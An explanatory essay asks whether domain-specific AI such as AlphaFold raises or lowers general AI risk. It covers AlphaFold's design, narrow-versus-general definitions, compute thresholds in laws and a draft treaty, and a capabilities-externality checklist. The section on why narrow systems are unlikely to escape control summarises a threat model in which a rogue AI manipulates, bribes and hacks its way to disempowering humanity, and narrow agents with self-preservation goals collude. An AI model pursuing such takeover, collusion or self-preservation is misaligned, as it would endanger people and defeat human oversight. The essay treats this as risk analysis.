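# Do domain-specific AI advances such as protein structure prediction raise or lower the risk from general AI?

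## AlphaFold and the question it raises

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence (AI) system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold is the standard example of domain-specific AI, which is trained for one field or task and is of little use outside it. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks across fields, and most fears of an AI catastrophe concern systems of this kind. Successes like AlphaFold's might raise the danger from general-purpose AI, lower it or leave it unchanged. Judging which requires knowing what AlphaFold does and how it works.

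### The problem AlphaFold solved

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and kinesin moves large molecules within cells. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds (Nobel Prize teaching slides, 2024). The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

Reading a protein's sequence costs a few cents, but measuring its shape takes months of work, usually with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, according to Nielsen (2023) in *How is AI impacting science?*. As a result, scientists had measured structures for only around 100,000 unique proteins, against billions of known sequences, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17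 per cent of the amino acids, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Scientists had worked on this for about 50 years, using two approaches. Some simulated the physics of folding, which takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for clues to the shape in proteins' evolutionary history. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the system famous, draws on both approaches.

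### How AlphaFold 2 works

To start a prediction, the user supplies a protein's sequence, and standard software searches databases of billions of others for its evolutionary relatives, often the same protein in other species. The software lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. Nielsen explains the intuition for why relatives help. If two amino acids sit far apart along the chain but tend to differ together between species, they probably touch in the folded protein, and evolution has preserved the fit between them. If experimenters have already measured the shapes of a few relatives, the system can use those as well.

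The alignment then enters the Evoformer, a part of the neural network made up of 48 processing blocks. Beside the alignment, the Evoformer keeps a second table with a cell for every pair of amino acids in the protein, so a chain of 300 amino acids gives 90,000 cells. Each cell holds numbers that encode how the two amino acids relate in space. In every block, the network uses the alignment to update the pair table and uses the pair table to adjust how much weight it gives to different parts of the alignment.

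Geometry constrains the pair table. The distances between any three points A, B and C must satisfy

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C),

so if A lies 5 units from B and B lies 5 units from C, then A and C cannot be 20 units apart. Most tables of pairwise distances break this rule somewhere and correspond to no possible object. Jumper and colleagues therefore built the Evoformer to revise each pair by way of the triangles it belongs to, using two sides to correct the third.

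Next, a structure module turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds until they form the protein's backbone. During this stage it can break the bonds between neighbours in the chain, which lets it improve every part of the protein at once without swinging the whole chain round each time one link moves. Small networks predict the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that hang off the backbone.

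The system then feeds its output back in and repeats the process, which the designers call recycling. To see how the predicted structure developed, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. One protein reached its final form within the first few layers. A hard one, from the virus that causes COVID-19, went through several rearrangements and needed nearly all of the network's layers.

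Each prediction comes with a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. It estimates how closely the predicted surroundings of that amino acid will match a measured structure. Across 10,795 protein chains, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, which is high enough for biologists to use it to judge which regions to trust. A second score covers the relative position of a protein's parts, since two parts can each be right while their arrangement is wrong. When it released the system, Google DeepMind (2021) warned users that the predictions would sometimes be wrong and advised them to read the coordinates together with these scores.

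AlphaFold 2's network has 93 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its basic training data were the experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that by Nielsen's count held about 170,000 at the time. To add to these, the developers had a trained network predict structures for some 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, training general-purpose models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. AlphaFold 2 took little computation by that standard. Its accuracy came from good data and a design closely fitted to proteins.

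### What it achieved, and what came after

Claims to have solved structure prediction go back to the 1990s. Since 1994, a blind test called CASP has tested methods every two years by asking modellers to predict unpublished protein structures from their sequences. At the fourteenth round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had an error of 2.8. Nielsen gives the longer trend on a different scale, which is very roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. Winners in the 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest category of proteins.

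The result held up outside the contest. On 3,144 chains that entered the archive after the training cut-off and had no close match in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. Memorisation does not explain the performance. Nielsen writes that OpenFold, an open near-copy of AlphaFold 2, slightly beat the first AlphaFold of 2018 even when its builders retrained it on just 1,000 randomly chosen structures.

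AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that take their shape mainly from contact with other, different proteins. Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and predicting those changes remains hard. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem, but Randolph points out in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that this verdict applies to a specific benchmark.

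AlphaFold is widely used in large part because it is distributed free. Google DeepMind and the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI run the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which offers over 260 million predicted structures, more than a thousand times the number of measured structures in the original training archive. More than 3 million researchers have used it, according to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

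*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that extends prediction from proteins to their complexes with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 simplifies the Evoformer and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, much as image generators do with pixels. This change introduced a new fault, because the diffusion model can generate plausible structure in regions that have none. AlphaFold 3 also still predicts only static shapes.

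In a 2025 benchmark, AlphaFold 3 was also less accurate on drug-like molecules and binding sites unlike those in its training data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs presented its successor, IsoDDE, which more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in that benchmark and also predicts how strongly a molecule will bind. In May the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Researchers used it to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and Biohub reports that the designs worked in the laboratory. The field has therefore moved from predicting the shapes of natural proteins towards designing new ones, which matters for both medicine and misuse.

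AlphaFold has remained a narrow system. It takes a sequence, returns coordinates and confidence scores, and stops. For a protein of 384 amino acids, this takes about a minute. AlphaFold does not plan, converse, write code or act. It has no tools, no access to a computer beyond its own calculation, and no objective that persists after the run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because such models adapt to many molecular tasks, but all of those tasks concern biological molecules.

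### What general AI risk means

General AI risk is the chance of catastrophe from general-purpose AI. It takes three forms: malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. These correspond to the categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also covers lesser harms such as fraud and unreliable advice. The definition here includes only the severe harms in each category.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse means that people use AI to do deliberate harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The third form, disruption of society, comes from the wide use of capable AI across the economy and can happen without malicious use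 or loss of control. Job losses are the familiar worry, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes a more extreme version in which people hand over so many important functions to machines that humanity can no longer govern itself.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrow a formula from the engineering of dangerous systems:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them when they do. With car crashes, for example, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The multiplication sign in the formula means only that the factors interact, and nobody can use it to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The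 formula is useful because it shows that a risk can change while the source of danger stays the same.

The two also give an extended version, which divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, and the risk then has no upper limit. For dangers of this type, prevention matters far more than recovery plans.

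### The question, stated exactly

The question is whether a domain-specific advance raises general AI risk, lowers it or barely changes it, and how large the effect is. The effect is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the risk given that the advance happened when it did, and R₀ is the risk over the same period if the advance had not happened then.

More than a hundred other groups competed against AlphaFold 2, so the sensible comparison is with a world in which somebody predicts protein structures equally well some years later. That delay is the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier something happens because of an advance. The effect on risk also depends on the period considered. If an advance brings powerful general-purpose AI forward by a year, it almost automatically raises the risk up to any fixed date, but it raises the long-run risk only if society is less prepared when the technology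 arrives.

An advance can change the total risk by three routes. One is the capability route, in which the advance may supply methods, money or skilled people that make general-purpose AI stronger or bring it sooner, or may draw those resources away from it. This changes the hazard in the formula, and an earlier arrival can also leave society more vulnerable.

A general-purpose AI could use a specialised system, such as a protein model, to do damage that it could not have done alone. People could also cause a catastrophe using a biological model without any general-purpose AI. That is not general AI risk on the definition above, so it should be counted separately. Leaving it out altogether would make the advance look safer than it is.

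In the defence route, an advance strengthens society's protections, which lower exposure and vulnerability. In September 2026 Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened a section of their database for proteins from viruses with pandemic potential, to support work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. A vaccine protects people whether a pathogen came from nature, a terrorist or a misused AI model. Knowledge of viral proteins could conceivably help an attacker too, so a single dataset may be part of both the harm route and the defence route.

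Whether a system is dangerous and whether its existence changes the total risk are separate questions. The first concerns what someone could do with the system, and the second concerns everything that happens because it exists. A model with some potential for misuse can lower the total risk if it strengthens defences more than it helps attackers. A harmless model can raise the total risk if people who gained their skills building it go on to work on general AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that several of AlphaFold's creators have moved to Google's Gemini language models or to the rival developer Anthropic.

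Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to take such indirect effects seriously. Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back to one root cause, so they miss feedback loops, competitive pressure and other diffuse influences. They use this point to argue that safety research can be worthwhile without a direct link to a particular failure. By the same reasoning, other work can add to the danger without such a link.

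It also makes weak arguments easy to construct. Almost any advance in computing is connected to general-purpose AI through people, ideas or money, but the connection alone doesn't establish the direction or size of the effect. The researchers who left AlphaFold for language models may have brought valuable skills, but some of them might have joined language-model teams years earlier if there had been no protein problem to work on.

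## What makes an AI system general rather than domain-specific

An AI system's range of tasks, level of ability and degree of autonomy often vary separately. A program can be superhuman at one task, mediocre at a thousand, or free to act on its own in a tiny field. People call systems like AlphaFold "narrow", which suggests few tasks, modest ability and no autonomy. The combination of these properties affects general AI risk more than the label does, but the label still matters in practice because laws and draft treaties have begun to treat general and specialised systems differently.

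### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, or can learn to do with little further training. Skill is how well it does them, and autonomy is how much it does without a person choosing or approving each step. All three come in degrees. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, has great skill but almost no breadth. A small language model is broad but not very skilled, since it will attempt a poem, a tax question or a computer program and do each badly. A program that bids in online auctions may act by itself all day but have little breadth or skill.

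Breadth is the hardest of these to judge, because a system's training task can be a poor guide to it. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, a task that sounds narrow but produces broad systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that the training text records people doing nearly every kind of mental work, and a model can predict it well only by learning to do much of that work. In driving, fairly small systems can be fairly reliable, but Aguirre notes that making them reliable enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver has to know, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road.

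Protein sequences and measured structures contain the information AlphaFold needs to predict new structures, and greater accuracy would not require it to learn about people, money or computers. For any narrow task, it therefore helps to ask how much a system must understand about the world to do the task extremely well.

Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also distinguishes general from narrow AI by how predictable it is. A system has a scope (the fields in which it works), behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and results (its actual outputs). With narrow AI, only the results are hard to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. With general-purpose AI, all three can surprise the developers. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, acquired abilities that its trainers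 had neither intended nor predicted. General systems are therefore harder to test, because testers look for the behaviour they expect.

A learning method with wide uses can produce domain-specific systems, so even a careful classification has borderline cases. Aguirre's table lists AlphaFold as narrow AI but puts MuZero beside GPT-4 as general-purpose. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of video games without knowing the rules beforehand. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game.

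### Where Aguirre places the danger

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means skill at mental tasks. Only humans currently have all three. A machine that had them could replace people altogether and pursue an aim across many fields without human direction.

If an AI system lacks autonomy, generality or capability, people have to supply what is missing. A highly capable general system that only answers questions needs somebody to act on the answers. A self-driving car is capable and autonomous, but people must do everything except the driving. A general assistant that acts independently but isn't very capable will make mistakes that its users can catch.

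Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, which would make them responsible for harm even if they were not at fault. Executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small, or controllable to a guaranteed standard. AlphaFold would easily qualify for this exemption because it is narrow, passive and small. Aguirre wants companies to build tools like it instead of AGI.

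Aguirre acknowledges in his notes that the scheme has limits. He thinks an expert virology system, for example, should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. The three-way combination therefore does not capture every serious danger. It fits loss of control well but misuse less well, because a malicious user can supply the autonomy and wider knowledge that the system lacks.

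Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the others. His example is a highly general and capable system, which somebody could probably turn into an autonomous agent without much difficulty. AlphaFold gives less reason for worry. AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecules than AlphaFold 2, but it gained no abilities outside molecular biology and is no more autonomous. The warning seems most plausible when the skill being improved is itself widely useful, like the reasoning and planning that Hendrycks and Mazeika count among general capabilities.

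### Why a narrow system is unlikely to escape control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists protein structure prediction, chess and cancer detection as narrow fields in which machines already surpass people. It concludes that systems limited to such fields are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

Bengio and colleagues sketch how a rogue system could take control. It would plan carefully and gather resources and skills, gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. They also say that trying to anticipate the exact route a superintelligence would take is futile, just as nobody can predict the moves by which a chess program will win. These claims are in tension, because if nobody can foresee the route, nobody can be sure which abilities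 it requires. The tension is mild for narrow systems, because a system can only exploit what it knows something about, and a chess program knows only about chess.

The next premise is that such a plan requires particular abilities. The paper discusses deception, persuasion, programming, hacking, AI research and long-term planning. A system might manage without one or two of these, but it would at least need some way to influence people or computers. AlphaFold encodes a great deal of information about molecules, but it can only return coordinates to a user.

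Bengio and colleagues point to more than a decade of evidence that learning systems benefit greatly from training on many tasks and fields, because knowledge from one field helps with reasoning in another. This is why the leading systems are generalists, and why they sometimes show skills that nobody trained them for. A system trained only on proteins has no comparable range of knowledge to combine.

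This premise holds only if the training data were narrow. If a company makes a specialist by training a general model further on, say, medical records, the specialist will keep much of the general model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues suggest a safer approach, in which a general system without goals generates examples from a single field and developers train a new model on those examples alone. Customers might see no difference between the two specialists, but only the second is narrow in the sense the argument requires.

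Finally, training in the field must not give the system any of the dangerous abilities. Protein structure meets this condition, but computer security and persuasion do not. A system that only finds and exploits software flaws is narrow by any ordinary definition, yet it has one of the skills most useful for an escape, so narrowness alone does not make a system safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore say developers should choose the field carefully.

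If all of these premises hold, a narrow system cannot escape human control by itself, but the paper allows exceptions. Narrow agents with self-preservation goals might collude, one contributing hacking and another persuasion. A narrow agent might also find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

Both exceptions require an agent, which Bengio and colleagues analyse into three parts: affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They claim that the dangers they describe require all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. AlphaFold was trained to match measured structures and has no preference about how people use its predictions. It also has almost no affordances and no knowledge of people, so it is hard to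 see why or how it would collude. The exceptions apply more to specialised agents, such as one that runs a robotic drug-discovery laboratory. For these agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend strict limits on possible actions, with a second AI system to check them.

The argument is persuasive for AlphaFold, but it covers only loss of control caused by the narrow system, not what people might do with that system or what its invention might contribute to general AI. It also applies only to a system on its own. When a general-purpose agent uses AlphaFold as a tool, the combination has the agent's breadth and autonomy as well as AlphaFold's skill, so any assessment has to consider the two together.

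### AlphaFold 3 as a hard case

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 called an AI model general-purpose if it could perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, and gave AlphaFold 3 as an example. A month later, Bengio's paper with Cohen and colleagues used protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow field. The 2026 edition of the report still classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

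The disagreement is mostly about how to count tasks, and no property of the model determines which count is right. A biologist might reasonably say that predicting how a protein binds to DNA and how it binds to a drug are different tasks, since different laboratories study them with different methods. A programmer might call them one task, because in both cases the model takes a list of molecules and returns the positions of their atoms.

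The range of knowledge that a system's tasks require is a more useful measure of its generality than the number of tasks. AlphaFold 3's tasks all draw on the same knowledge of how molecules behave. A chatbot that plans a journey, corrects a computer program and drafts a legal letter draws on knowledge of geography, software, law and what people want. The chatbot would be more general even if someone divided AlphaFold 3's molecular work into a longer list of tasks.

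Whether a system counts as general also depends on the purpose of the classification. Officials who worry about biological misuse have good reason to treat AlphaFold 3 as general within biology, because they cannot list all its uses in advance. An assessment of loss of control should focus on whether a model has knowledge and abilities that would help it act against people. AlphaFold 3 is as limited in this respect as AlphaFold 2, so it counts as domain-specific in a discussion of general AI risk.

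Newer biological models fit the domain-specific category less neatly. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, was trained on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins and can generate new ones. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA from across all of life. It can estimate the effects of mutations and generate new stretches of genome. Both models learn in a similar way to language models and do a wider range of work than AlphaFold, but their abilities are still mostly limited to biology.

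### How laws draw the line

Legislators need a test that officials can apply, and most have turned to computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT-4 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOPs. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do as many.

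Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The second condition is a rough measure of breadth, because people can express almost any task in language. The guidelines exclude models that exceed the computing threshold but do only one job, such as transcribing speech. A protein model that outputs atomic coordinates would normally fall outside the definition, however much computing its training used.

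The United States once did nearly the reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the European definition is meant to identify models with many uses, while the American threshold was meant to identify models with knowledge that could help to make a weapon. Aguirre mentions the order as a precedent for treating a virology system more strictly than its narrowness would suggest.

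A more recent American proposal to ban superintelligence defines it by ability. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the proposal on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline by Sanders and Casar, gives two alternative definitions. One covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

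AlphaFold clearly falls outside the definition based on disempowerment. It should also fall outside the one based on breadth, but the phrase "domains or tasks" again raises the problem of how to count them. AlphaFold 3 outperforms people on many molecular tasks, and a lawyer reading the phrase literally could call that a broad range. The outline lists no exemption for scientific models, and it proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for attempts to evade the ban. A statute with such penalties should make clear that performing many tasks in one field is not enough to meet the definition.

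### The draft treaty's thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has proposed much tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get official approval, and the treaty would ban larger runs. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect.

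Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what a system can do, but they chose computing power because anyone can calculate the size of a training run, while nobody can predict a new model's abilities with confidence before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of plans for international AI agreements, compares four proposed bans that use this measure. Their thresholds range from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the others, including Aguirre's. This thousandfold difference suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses.

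The treaty would also bring large groups of AI chips under inspection. Anyone could keep chips with up to the combined speed of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so in one week 16 of them could perform at most

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 10²² FLOP.

A laboratory with the largest permitted private cluster could reach the reporting threshold in about a week. Reaching the 10²⁴ ban would take nearly two years with the chips running at full speed, which makes secret training on that scale impractical.

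The draft allows exemptions, called carve-outs, for specialised research such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out could permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a run in the middle band. In the version of *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a carve-out requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, and a medium-sized run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The version by Scher and colleagues instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could delay another country's protein model.

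### Four biological models against the thresholds

Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, which he gives as about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so AlphaFold would have needed 2 × 10²⁰. That is probably too low for AlphaFold 2. Each of the 128 TPU cores that ran for eleven days had a top speed of about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations a second. Even at top speed throughout, the total would have been

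128 × 6.2 × 10¹³ × 950,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the hardware's top speed, which gives roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The total is below 10²² at either speed. The hardware was equivalent to about eight H100s, so AlphaFold 2's developers could have trained it under the treaty without telling anybody.

AlphaFold 3 took roughly 20 days on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. At a third of their top speed, this comes to a little over 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is in the band that requires approval. EvolutionaryScale gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, just over the limit for a ban. For Evo 2, a standard rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, and the largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

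6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table shows how each rule would treat a new training run of the same kind and size, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI's draft treaty | Former US order | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 7.5 × 10²¹ | free | no report | not general-purpose |
| AlphaFold 3 | about 4 × 10²² | needs approval | no report | not general-purpose |
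| ESM3 (largest) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | banned without a carve-out | report | not general-purpose |
| Evo 2 (largest) | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | banned without a carve-out | report | not general-purpose |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | banned | no report | general-purpose |

The treaty's thresholds work well at both ends of the table. They leave AlphaFold 2 unrestricted and stop GPT-4 without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a broad range of tasks. They work less well in the middle. Evo 2 used nearly as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and describe as close to the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 can converse, reason and write software, while Evo 2 reads and writes DNA. A rule based on computing power alone would treat the two models similarly.

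This matters more under a stricter rule. Aguirre would require reports on runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and ban those above 10²⁷, so all four biological models would fall below his limits. The threshold in MIRI's draft is low enough to catch two of them, ESM3 and Evo 2, and their developers would need exemptions. They might well get them on the grounds that the models are medical technology, but officials would then have to judge what each model is for, which a numerical threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

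Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models. EvolutionaryScale publicly released a small version of ESM3 trained with less than 10²¹ FLOP, and the treaty would not require a report on a model of that size even if it posed a biological risk. General models can also fall below the limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. A threshold that now separates harmless systems from dangerous ones would have to keep falling, and it would cover more scientific models as it fell.

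Training compute also does not measure how much computation a model uses to answer a question. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a test of visual puzzles. One answer may have taken as much computation as all of AlphaFold 2's training. Aguirre would therefore also limit how fast a system can run. MIRI's treaty would monitor what chips are doing, but its numerical limits apply to training.

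### What a rule on research methods catches

Because algorithms keep improving, MIRI would also restrict research. An early version of the rule, *Article VIII* on the book's website, covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced general systems) if it would make models more capable or AI work more efficient. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines these methods to include network architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data. The rule has no exemption for research aimed at a particular application.

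The later version by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and materials science, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also includes scientific discovery among the permitted uses.

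A rule based on method can separate projects that a computing threshold treats alike, and can also distinguish between parts of a single project. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates are built around the geometry of distances between points and would be hard to use in a chatbot. The same team also trained a new network on an older one's confident predictions, a technique that need not involve proteins. Under the website's version of the rule, officials could restrict an improvement to that technique if it also helped frontier models, even if its inventors cared only about biology. The later version would permit the same work unless it advanced general abilities.

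The research rule therefore covers the most important concern for the capability route, a widely useful method inside a harmless system. AlphaFold 2 used too little computing for any plausible threshold to have stopped it, but a project that small can produce an influential idea.

The treaty's provisions partly conflict. Under Scher and colleagues' version, any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list. If a team invented a new architecture for predicting how drugs bind to proteins, Article VIII would allow the research, but a training run the size of AlphaFold 3's could not use the architecture until officials added it to the list or granted an exemption. In practice, the treaty would leave small-scale biology unrestricted but put larger projects through a slow approval process.

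The harder problem is judging a method before its uses are known. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper that was mainly about translating between languages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Officials who judged it by the paper's main application would have seen a better translation system, and would have had to test it on other tasks to recognise what else it could do.

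## How to measure whether an advance adds to general capabilities

To find out whether a specialised advance helps general-purpose AI, researchers need a measure of general capability and a way to compare general models with and without the advance. The best-known statistics in this area instead measure how much general progress helps with a specialised task. A reader could easily confuse the two effects and conclude that protein research speeds up general AI merely because better chatbots know more biology.

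### Side effects on general ability

A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work done for another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term for research on AI safety. A researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a safety test could improve the particular skill the test measures, or could build a more intelligent model, which will probably do better on most tests, including that one. The second approach has a capabilities externality because it also produces a stronger general model.

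The safety-capabilities balance compares an advance's gain in safety with its gain in general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure both and to show that safety improved more than it would have through general progress alone. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether. They note that a more intelligent model may avoid accidents but may also do more damage if someone misuses it, so they don't treat intelligence as bad in itself.

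Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The share of photographs that a model labels correctly was long the main measure of progress in computer vision. They plot this accuracy against skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary models lie along a rising line because more accurate models also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. A method that only moves a model further along the line makes it no safer than its accuracy would predict. Some methods lift a model above the line, which shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without much effect on general ability.

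The same plot would work with protein structure prediction on the vertical axis. A laboratory that got better predictions by training a larger language model would move along the line, and one that got them from better measurements of proteins would move straight up. The idea of a balance is harder to apply here, because predicting protein structures is not a safety property. Any safety benefit from AlphaFold has to come from what people do with the predictions, such as designing vaccines.

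### A checklist for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika turn these ideas into six questions, part of a longer questionnaire for safety researchers to fill in about their own papers. The table summarizes each question and gives the reason for asking it and a plausible answer for AlphaFold 2.

| Question | Reason for asking | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Makes the researcher state the case for the work | The case would rest on medical and defensive uses |
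| How might it hasten general capabilities or catastrophe? | Makes the researcher look for drawbacks | Reusable training techniques, and staff who move to general AI |
| Does it advance a task that capabilities researchers usually study? | A yes suggests an externality | No, the task came from biology |
| Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or self-supervised learning? | A yes suggests an externality | Possibly, through training on its own confident predictions |
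| In people, does skill at the task go with general cognitive ability or education? | Tests whether the skill is tied to general intelligence | Uninformative, since people cannot do the task unaided |
| Does any safety gain depend on advancing other capabilities or the study of AI? | A yes suggests a relatively large externality | Mostly no, since the gain would come through biology |

No single answer settles whether an advance adds to general capabilities, and the question about general goals is so broad that the answer could be yes for almost any machine learning paper. Completing the sheet takes a lot of judgement, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples show. One example covers a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the players' actions. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers changed a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 could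 generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge this as a contribution to general capabilities, but leave the box for general goals unticked because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. It lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive, which suggests that it has no externality, but other research found that a form of it improved language models overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika again leave the box unticked, because they judge this to be a one-off gain with little room for more.

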